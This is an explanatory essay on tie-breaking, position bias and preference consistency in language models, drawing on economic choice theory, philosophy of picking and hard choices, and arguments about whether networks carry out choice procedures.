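Dym and colleagues address this by sorting the items in several ways and averaging the network's outputs, giving less weight to any sorting in which two items nearly tie. They tested this on handwritten digits, each converted into 100 points in random order. A plain network identified 25.5% of the digits. Sorting the points from left to right raised this to 85.6%, and the weighted average of 25 sortings raised it to 88.7%.

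Averaging keeps the scores continuous, but it does not break ties. A blend is sometimes acceptable, as when someone who cannot decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream has half of each. But a driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road, another of Lamport's examples, would hit the tree by averaging left and right.

A fixed sorting rule breaks ties if the options have different names. *Prism-1* (2026), which presents a decision model whose scores do not depend on position, argues that sorting only turns the influence of position into a convention. For example, if ties go to the first item in alphabetical order, chicken will always win a tie with steak, but it would lose if the steak were called "beef".

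### What breaks ties in language models

A language model's input includes the order of the text, so two identical options in a prompt still differ in their labels and positions. If these differences had no effect on the logits, the options would remain tied, and a program that samples from the softmax would choose between them at random. But in most models researchers have tested, labels and positions have a large effect.

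Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve language models a choice between two investment portfolios, A and B, with the same expected return and risk. An unbiased chooser would give each label half the probability, but nine of the twelve models gave one label more than 95% on average. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at about 58% to 42%. Six of the seven models with public weights leaned towards the first option, while Gemma 4 leaned towards the second. The wording of the prompt could also affect the split. For Ministral 3 8B, it was about 96 to 4 when the prompt described the portfolios in sentences and about 64 to 36 when it set them out compactly.

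Buchanan and Foster note that this bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, because the investor gets the same thing either way. They also tested the seven public models on portfolios that differed. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the portfolio in the same position both times.

| The two portfolios | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
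| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| Equally good by a formula fitted to the model's other choices | 42% |

Position therefore acts like a small bonus added to one option's score, which often decides the outcome when the two options are close but makes no difference when one is clearly better.

Models show a similar pattern on questions with a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models a four-option test covering 57 subjects, first with every right answer at A, then with every right answer at B, and so on. The small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 15.3 percentage points higher with the right answer in its best position than in its worst. The difference was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. Asking models to think step by step cut the difference from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4. The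 bias nearly disappeared in a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their thinking before choosing between portfolios, position bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds in favour of the first of two equally good portfolios rose from about 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Qwen3-8B switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second, more strongly than before. This is probably because reasoning can find the right answer to an exam question, but a trade-off between return and risk doesn't have one. All four models were small, so larger ones may behave differently.

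When options are equal, a network may favour some because of their position in the list or their labels, and removing one bias can leave the other. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters built for multiple-choice decisions. They gave twelve options the same description and assigned the letter labels at random. An even split would give each place on the list 8.3% of the probability, but the most favoured place received 18% and the least favoured 4%. Khan and L then retrained the model with a layout that gives every option the same starting position and prevents the options from influencing one another while the model processes them. The most favoured place then received 1.2 times as much probability as the least favoured, but the model still gave some letters more probability than others.

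On ordinary questions, reordering the options changed Laya's answer 25.8% of the time. The new layout and the retraining together reduced this to 0.5%. Most of the original model's changes came on questions where its confidence was low. Its answer changed on 54% of questions in the lowest-confidence third and 8% in the highest-confidence third.

Which position a model favours depends on the model and the task. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined quizzes written by language models, which could put the right answer in any position. Llama models usually made it A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models used B and C most. When the options had no letters, the right answer shifted towards the first position. Models may also favour early options more when the list is longer. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models' answers shifted towards the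 front of the list as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were evenly spread. This also happened when the options were numbered in reverse, so a preference for low numbers alone cannot explain it.

### Picking and choosing

A person who takes the first of two identical things has also selected by position, and philosophers disagree about whether to call that a choice. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), reserve "choosing" for decisions made for reasons and use "picking" for cases where people are strictly indifferent between the alternatives. A shopper facing a row of Campbell's soup cans has a reason to take a can, but no reason to take one can rather than another. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser argue that picking is everywhere in modern life, which would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

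The distinction fits choice functions that can return several options. Given a row of identical cans, such a function returns all of them. Picking is the further step of taking one can from that set, which no ranking describes.

The shopper may have a reason to take the nearest can, since it takes the least effort to reach, but this does not support the objection that she always has a reason, because two cans can be equally near. She may then reach for the one on the right because she is right-handed, which explains her movement but is not something she counted in the can's favour. The bias towards option A in a language model similarly explains the output but is not a point in favour of portfolio A. Tossing a coin would still involve picking, because the shopper first has to decide which can will be heads.

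There is some evidence that picking and choosing differ in the brain. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose between pairs of charities while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. In some trials the choice determined which charity would receive a $1,000 donation. In others the choice was arbitrary, because both charities would receive $500 regardless. The researchers found the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements, before the arbitrary choices but not before the meaningful ones.

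Maoz and colleagues suggest that the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations that accumulate until they trigger a movement. Noise similarly supplies the starting gap between the two competing units when the evidence is equal. Whether such randomness could make a choice free is a separate question. The finding weakens a well-known argument against free will, based on the claim that the brain has settled on an action before the person is aware of deciding. Much of the evidence for that argument comes from arbitrary movements, such as flexing a wrist whenever one chooses.

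The missing signal does not prove that the brain uses a different mechanism for choices that matter. Weighing two charities may produce other electrical activity that masks the build-up. Researchers also average over many trials to see the readiness potential, so a build-up that started at a different time in each trial could disappear from the average. Even if people have two mechanisms, a network may not need both.

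### Hard choices

Picking is not appropriate for every choice that lacks a clear best option. Someone deciding between careers in law and music may find neither better, yet would not want to pick one as she would pick a can of soup. In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues that rational choice theory does not allow for this kind of difficulty, because if the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be hard.

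The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The main argument is that if the two careers were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as an extra £500 a year in law, would make it the better choice. Most people would still find the decision hard, so the careers were not equal.

A choice function can represent this pattern, although no single ranking can. Given law and music, it returns both. When a better-paid law career is added, it returns that career and music, but not the original law career. This violates Sen's property beta, as the traveller's choices did.

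The philosopher John Broome instead argues that "better than" is vague, like "bald", and that hard choices are borderline cases. Others hold that one career is in fact better but people don't know which. All three accounts allow someone to remain undecided after one option is slightly improved, so this behaviour alone can't show which account is correct.

In a language model, position bias can produce the same behaviour. Buchanan and Foster estimate that in Llama 3.1 70B, being listed first adds about 0.59 to a portfolio's logit on average, while an extra percentage point of return adds at most 0.16. A program that always takes the higher logit will therefore choose the first of two equally good portfolios, and will still choose it when the second pays one point more, because the extra return adds less than being listed first. A researcher who tested only one order might wrongly conclude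 that the first portfolio was better. Testing both orders would show that the answer changes with the order, but the researcher might then mistake position bias for evidence that the portfolios were on a par.

Chang also argues that when people's existing reasons don't settle a hard choice, they can commit themselves to one option, and the commitment gives them a new reason to pursue it. Philosophers call this a voluntarist reason because it comes from the will. Critics object that a person could just as well have committed to the other career, so the new reason looks as arbitrary as a coin toss. Chang answers that people shape who they are through such commitments. A person who commits to law has made it her own, while one who picks it by coin toss may be no more attached to it than before.

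Swanepoel and Corks (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* that creating a voluntarist reason in a tie is a hallmark of agency, and that AI systems fail this test because their current tie-breaking mechanisms cannot create such reasons.

The soup cans are a problem for this test. The shopper takes one without creating any reason to prefer it, and nobody concludes that she is not an agent. Swanepoel and Corks could reply that an agent needs only the ability to create such reasons and need not use it every time. But a programmer could build a system that breaks a tie at random, records the result and gives the selected option extra weight from then on. Its later choices would be consistent in much the same way as a committed person's. To maintain that this system fails the test, Swanepoel and Corks would have to explain why the recorded weight is not a reason the system has created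 for itself.

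## Do language models choose as if from one ranking?

People who have a favourite dish sometimes order something else. Economists describe this with random utility models, in which each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. A single ranking can therefore produce different choices on different occasions. A language model's answers also vary when they are sampled, and the sampling step is mathematically a random utility model.

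### Softmax as a noisy comparison

Suppose a language model gives a logit of 2 to the answer "A" and 1 to the answer "B". A program can draw an answer using the softmax probabilities, or it can add a random number to each logit and take the answer with the higher total. If the random numbers are 0.2 for A and 1.5 for B, the totals are 2.2 and 2.5, and the answer is B. Each answer has the same probability under both methods if the random numbers are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Temperature multiplies the random numbers, so at a temperature of 0.5 the same two draws give totals of 2.1 and 1.75, and the answer is A.

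Buchanan and Foster prove this for any number of answers, and the case of two shows how the proof works. For each Gumbel draw e, let t = exp(−e), so that a high draw gives a small t. It follows from the formula above that t exceeds any positive number s with probability exp(−s). At a temperature of 1, A wins if 2 + e(A) is greater than 1 + e(B), which is the same as t(B) being greater than exp(−1) × t(A), or 0.368 × t(A). If t(A) has the value t, this happens with probability exp(−0.368t). Averaging over all values of t, which have density exp(−t), gives

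P(A) = ∫ exp(−t) × exp(−0.368t) dt = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Softmax gives the same figure, because exp(2)/[exp(2) + exp(1)] equals 1/[1 + exp(−1)]. At a temperature of 0.5 the noise is half as large, so 0.368 becomes exp(−2), or 0.135, and A's probability rises to 0.88.

The economist Daniel McFadden proposed this model in 1972 for human choices, where researchers have to infer the values from what people choose. When a language model's weights are public, researchers can read the values directly, because they are the logits. But the proof does not show that the language model has preferences, because it works for any logits, including those for the next word after "The capital of France is". It also applies to each prompt separately. A language model could rank a above b in one prompt and b above a in the next, and each answer would still fit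 a random utility model.

Within one prompt, softmax also makes the odds between two answers depend only on their own logits. The odds of A against B are exp(2)/exp(1), about 2.7 to 1. If a third answer with a logit of 1.5 is added, the probabilities become 0.51 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.31 for the third, and A is still about 2.7 times as likely as B. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. But offering a third option means changing the prompt, which can change the logits of A and B. If they become 1.5 and 1.4, the odds drop to 1.1 to 1. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the odds stay the same from one prompt to another.

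### Ranking portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested this in June 2026 with twelve models and menus of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) between 10% and 55%. The models had to reply with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the logits. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly asked each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers.

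List position acts as a tie-breaker in these models, so the researchers presented most menus in both orders and removed the effect of position. For example, suppose the first option leads by 1.4 when it is portfolio x and by 0.2 when it is portfolio y. Being first then adds 0.8, the average of the two leads, and x is ahead of y by 0.6, half the difference between the leads. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on six measures.

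| Measure | What a score of 1 means | Lowest of 12 models | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every answer comes from the menu | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with more return and less risk always gets the higher probability | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Continuity | If a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the lead changes hands on the way | 1.00 | 1.00 |
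| Transitivity | Whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Independence | Adding a clearly worse portfolio leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.12 | 0.92 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.96 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86. Coin flips would score 0.5, since the measure counts only cases where the first two comparisons already form a chain. The scores are corrected for position, so they describe each model's average over both orders.

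Independence was much weaker. Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.12 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.92 to a change of about 17%. Buchanan and Foster suggest that this failure is related to position bias, but the link looks weak. Gemma 2 9B treated identical portfolios almost evenly and still scored 0.33 on independence, while Ministral 3 8B strongly favoured one position and scored 0.82.

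The odds between two options can change without changing which is more likely, as when A goes from 30 times as likely as B to twice as likely. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

The wording of the prompt, however, can change the order too. The researchers summarised each model's choices with the formula

utility = μ − βR,

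where μ is the expected return, R is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. Their values of R are 164 and 1,044. Qwen3-8B's formula gives the safe portfolio 7.5 and the risky one 8.8, while Ministral's gives them 6.1 and 0.1, so the two models should choose differently.

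But when the prompt set out the same numbers in a compact format, Ministral's β dropped to 0.0043. At that value the risky portfolio comes out slightly ahead, 7.5 to 7.3. Ministral's choices were largely transitive with both wordings (0.99 and 0.89), so it had something close to a ranking each time, but the ranking changed with the wording. Asking for reasoning before the answer also shifted the estimates, reducing the β of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.0050.

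Developers can deliberately give a model a ranking through further training. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to match the formula, each with a chosen β, and penalised them for favouring a position or changing the odds when a worse option appeared. On new menus, the copy with a target of 0.0045 had a β of 0.00456, and the copy with a target of 0.0001 had a β of 0.000087. Both chose almost evenly between identical portfolios. Independence improved from 0.92 to 0.95 in the copy with the lower target but fell to 0.80 in the other. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show whether a developer trained a ranking into a model.

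### Utility engineering

Portfolios that differ only in two numbers are easy to rank. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 much more varied outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the models would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, typically sampled ten answers to each prompt, and combined the answers.

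They then fitted a random utility model in which the noise follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, instead of the Gumbel. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. If the fitted utilities also predict choices between pairs that the researchers left out of the fitting, then the choices behave as if they came from one noisy ranking.

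The predictions became more accurate as models grew larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models, and they proposed "utility engineering" as a research programme to measure and change them.

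They also calculated exchange rates between human lives. For each country they fitted a curve, a × ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives, and then found the numbers of lives in different countries that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic, ten times as many lives add little utility when a is small, so even a slight preference for one country gives a rate of ten to one.

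The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of a single ranking than it may seem, because many of the 500 outcomes are far apart in desirability. Ranking an asteroid strike below a kayak, and a kayak below a large fall in poverty, requires no difficult comparison. If most triples were like this one, even a model with no settled order among similar outcomes would produce few cycles.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests the effect of forced choice by comparing models' answers about countries with and without a neutral option. It reports that a hierarchy of countries appears when the neutral option is missing, and argues that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask. In Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's terms, an indifferent chooser has to pick, and any regular habit in picking will look like a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's utilities stayed similar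 across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels, and in the middle of long programming tasks. But none of these checks gave the model a way to call two outcomes equal.

Models' judgments also fail a stricter test of amounts as well as order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person with certain preferences would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $400 for one item and $1,000 for another should need an extra $600 to trade the second for the first. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. The test concerned models' estimates of what somebody else wants, and a chooser can have a perfect ranking while being inconsistent about amounts, although exchange rates depend on both.

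*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) accepts that the rankings are consistent but questions whether they affect anything else the models do. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven models on religions, animal species, countries and policies, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. A panel of other language models compared the results without being told which outcome was at stake.

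Work for an outcome that the model ranked highly beat work for one that it ranked low in 51% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because the work they produced when urged to make an effort won 77% of the time. Work for a harmful outcome won only 41% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. The 51% result counts against treating the fitted utilities as general motives. The rankings may still be real, because a conscientious translator would also do equally good work for a cause she liked and one she liked less.

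### One noisy ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues' method treats every inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They asked seven models with public weights to compare 50 jokes by how funny they are, 50 cities by population and 50 radioactive isotopes by half-life. The fourth task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two people and the model chooses which. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings, and the options were labelled with random letters.

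If choices come from one noisy ranking, a wider gap between two options' values should make the higher-valued option win more often. The gap between a and c is the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. So if a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time, a must beat c at least 80% of the time. This requirement, called strong stochastic transitivity, holds for any shape of noise, as long as the noise in each value is drawn independently from the same distribution.

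Chawla and colleagues measured how far, on average, the models fell short of choosing as if from one ranking. They then fitted the best single noisy ranking they could find and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it to see how large a shortfall noise alone would produce. In nearly every combination of model and task, the model's shortfall was larger than that, even when they examined one wording and one order at a time. The typical excess varied greatly, from about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas to only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

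In one example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman. No single ranking can produce this cycle.

A mixture of rankings can. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings at random each time it answers, and each puts the person to sacrifice first:

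- athlete, executive, old woman
- executive, old woman, athlete
- old woman, athlete, executive

The athlete comes before the executive in two of the three rankings, the executive before the old woman in two, and the old woman before the athlete in two. Each of these choices therefore has a probability of two thirds, so together they form a cycle even though every ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in 1785, and Salant's committees of three produce cycles in the same way. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models may contain several rankings because they learn from text by millions of authors with conflicting values. They present the rankings as a description of behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism. This leaves open whether a mixture of rankings would amount to several agents.

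They estimated an effective number of rankings for each model. The number is 2 if the model uses two rankings equally often, and about 1.4 if it uses one of the two 90% of the time. An asterisk in the table marks an estimate whose calculation did not converge properly.

| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
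| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

The estimate for people combines answers from many individuals. The most common human ranking, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favors doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the most common human one.

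A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. Cities have one true order by population, but four of the seven models had an effective number of rankings above 2 on that task. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st out of 50 in its most common one. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as structured confusion about particular facts.

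The mixture generally predicted choices between new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, and its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But the estimated numbers of rankings are uncertain. The method allowed at most five, and it became unreliable at five in tests on artificial data, so the estimate of 4.9 may only mean that the method reached its limit. Some inconsistency also remains unexplained. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B failed the test for a single noisy ranking, but the mixture method found only one ranking.

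### A direct test of the mixture

A mixture of rankings can produce only weak cycles. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so in a mixture the probabilities of the three cannot add up to more than 2. The three rankings of the athlete, the executive and the old woman reach this limit. If each probability were 0.9, the total would be 2.7, and no mixture of rankings could produce it.

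Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used this limit and related ones to test five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They took existing one-sentence descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked the models which of two was morally worse. They repeated the 21 possible pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave twelve sets for each model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of the first token directly, with reasoning switched off.

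In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking agreed with the more probable answer on every pair. If the answers were coin flips, this would happen in about one set in 400. But the model gave every answer that fitted the ranking a probability of at least 90% in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 sets. The mixtures included every random utility model without ties, even those with correlated disturbances, so this is evidence against several rankings as well as one noisy ranking.

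A model can pass either test and fail the other. A single ranking only requires the model to choose the higher-ranked option in each pair at least half the time, while a mixture has to reproduce all 21 probabilities. Suppose a model chooses a over b and b over c every time, but a over c only half the time. The ranking a, b, c passes, because no probability falls below one half. A mixture fails, because the three probabilities in the cycle add up to 2.5. A cycle with probabilities of 0.6 fits a mixture but no single ranking.

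The order of the two descriptions had a large effect. Wasson and colleagues compared 30 pairs of sets that differed only in this order. In 26 pairs, the two sets gave different rankings or different violations that prevented a ranking. In one pair, Grok ranked physical harm the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Averaging hid these differences. When the researchers averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Gemini's averaged results passed the mixture test, although it had failed the test in all twelve sets. This can happen because averaging conflicting answers moves probabilities towards one half, and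 three probabilities of one half add up to 1.5, which is low enough to pass the test.

### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differed in what they asked the models to compare and in how much they averaged.

| Experiment | Options | Source of each probability | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios described by two numbers | Logits or repeated answers | Both orders |
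| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 varied outcomes | Repeated answers | Both orders |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 jokes, people, cities or isotopes | Repeated answers | Both orders and four wordings |
| Wasson and colleagues | Seven kinds of wrongdoing | First token | Nothing in the main tests |

The portfolio prompts contain all the information the model needs. A network that computes one score from each portfolio's return and risk will choose transitively, since numbers cannot form a cycle. City populations are also numbers, but the model has to recall them, and it may recall a different figure for the same city each time. With moral dilemmas, there may be no single quantity to compare. A model might choose between two people by age and between two others by occupation, and choices made on changing criteria can easily form a cycle.

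The studies disagree partly because they use different tests, so the same model could look almost perfectly consistent in one study and clearly inconsistent in another. If a model chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time and a over c 60% of the time, its choices are transitive by Buchanan and Foster's measure. They fail Chawla and colleagues' test, which would require the last figure to be at least 90%.

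Some of the apparent mixtures may also come from averaging, because Chawla and colleagues combined both orders and all four wordings when they estimated the number of rankings. If a model has one ranking for each wording, as Ministral nearly did with portfolios, the combined answers will look like a mixture even though the model uses only one ranking for any given prompt. Their controls show that inconsistency persists within a single wording and order, but they did not estimate the number of rankings separately for each combination.

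One-token answers are also limited because a model that reasons first may reach a different conclusion. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the moral choices more consistent. Chawla and colleagues still found inconsistency in models that reason before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B.

### What inconsistency shows

A chooser with inconsistent preferences can lose money. If it prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, a trader can charge it a small fee to swap b for a, another to swap a for c, and a third to swap c for b. The chooser then has b again and less money. Economists call this a money pump. A language model that shops for someone could be vulnerable to it, and sellers who control the order or wording of a menu could exploit the model even if its preferences don't form a cycle.

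But people can be inconsistent too. The order in which they read moral dilemmas can change their judgments, and Wasson and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether this effect is larger in language models. They also cite experiments in which human choices, including moral ones, fitted transitive models once the researchers allowed for noise. A direct comparison is difficult because people remember their earlier answers and may try to stay consistent with them, whereas Buchanan and Foster sent the models every question in a fresh session.

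Inconsistent choices don't show that a model fails to compare its options. A network could score both options on every menu and return the higher-scoring one, but compute new scores each time. If it scores a at 2 and b at 1 on the first menu, b at 2 and c at 1 on the second, and c at 2 and a at 1 on the third, its choices form a cycle even though it compared two scores every time. Consistent choices don't show that a model compares its options either, because a table of stored answers can follow one ranking without comparing anything.

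## When does a network carry out a choice procedure?

Suppose two programs recommend hotels and give identical answers on every menu of hotels. One scores the hotels and compares the scores, while the other looks up each menu in a table. Any evidence of this difference has to come from the programs' inner workings or their history.

### The look-up table argument

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a table like this to argue that inner workings matter to intelligence. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length, all the sensible versions of which its programmers have listed. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would reply as sensibly as a person does, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence, because it only searches a list.

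"Psychologism" is Block's name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If the doctrine is right, two systems could behave identically on every possible input while only one of them is intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

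A choice procedure is by definition a process, so whether a system carries one out does not depend on which view of intelligence is correct.

### What behaviour can reveal

Nobody could build Block's machine, because the list would be too long, so it doesn't settle whether a system that could exist might choose well without a choice procedure. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture", because nobody has defined its terms precisely enough to prove or refute it. One architecture that Garrabrant suggested would carry out a choice procedure. It has a model of the world and a goal, and it searches through possible outputs for one that the model predicts will reach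 the goal.

Garrabrant did not count a giant table as a direct counterexample, because something has to fill in the table. If a programmer copied the hotel table from the scoring program, the comparison took place earlier, in another program. His conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the system, in the history that produced it, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. This makes the conjecture easier to defend but less informative about networks. Training is a search through possible weights, so a network that makes no comparisons might still satisfy the conjecture because of how it was trained.

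*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) suggests excluding lookup tables by their size. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps and about 10³⁰ sequences of a hundred steps. A limit on the length of a system's description would exclude such a table but could admit a shorter program that behaves the same way.

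Language models are much too small to be complete tables that store a separate answer to every possible prompt. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 2,100 trillion possible prompts of only three tokens, or more than 300 for every bit.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how small a table can be. If a table has N entries, counting both inputs and outputs, and the i-th distinct entry appears kᵢ times, then even the best compression needs at least

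Σ kᵢ × log₂(N/kᵢ)

bits. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits correctly answers 502 questions, and all the questions and answers are different. A table would have 1,004 distinct entries and need at least 10,011 bits, so the program is not a table.

The argument is weaker for choices, because the same few answers recur. A reader of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* also objected that a program could use a formula to turn each input into a row number, so it would not need to store the inputs. The reader suggested counting only the distinct outputs, but a choice between two options has only two.

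Ruling out a table also doesn't show that a program compares anything. A program that always recommends the first hotel on the list is short and contains no table, but it compares nothing. Conversely, a program that looks up each hotel's score in a table and then compares the scores does carry out a choice procedure.

*Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* derives a little more structure from behaviour. It treats policies as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time, and considers how a policy's total success grows as its environment gets larger. A finite table must have a default action for inputs it does not list. As the environment grows, these inputs come to dominate, so the table's success grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action.

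A policy whose success grows faster than that of every such default policy therefore can't be a table. It must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, and a machine with finitely many states can do this only if it has at least two loops. According to the post, this is a long way from agent structure. A machine that goes left when its input ends in 0 and right when it ends in 1 has the required loops but does not compare left with right.

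Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much richer result in *General agents contain world models*. If a policy is good enough at a wide enough range of goals with several steps, anyone who can query it can work out approximately how its environment behaves. The method is to give the policy a choice between two ways of meeting a goal. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. She asks the policy to press the lever 100 times and have the door open either at least k times or fewer than k times. Each option requires a different first action, so that action shows which one the policy has chosen. If it switches from "at least" to "fewer" when k reaches about 70, the lever opens the door about 70% of the time.

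The accuracy depends on how many steps the goals have and how often the policy fails. Let n be the largest number of steps, and suppose the policy's chance of meeting any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For an outcome with true probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With 101 steps, a policy only half as successful as the best possible one is enough to recover a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1. But Richens and colleagues show that nobody can recover the environment's probabilities from a policy that pursues only immediate outcomes, even an optimal one.

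Two 2026 papers extend the theorem to partially observable environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* assumes that the environment can be reset so that the researcher can repeat her queries.

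These theorems cannot distinguish the two hotel programs, because they depend only on a policy's behavior. A table with the same policy would yield the same model of the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorems prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses that model to plan.

### Why a mapping is not enough

To find out whether a network carries out a choice procedure, researchers have to look inside it, and they need a criterion for what counts as carrying one out. An early proposal in philosophy was that a physical system runs a computation if its states can be matched with the computation's states so that both go through the same sequence. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this condition is trivially easy to meet.

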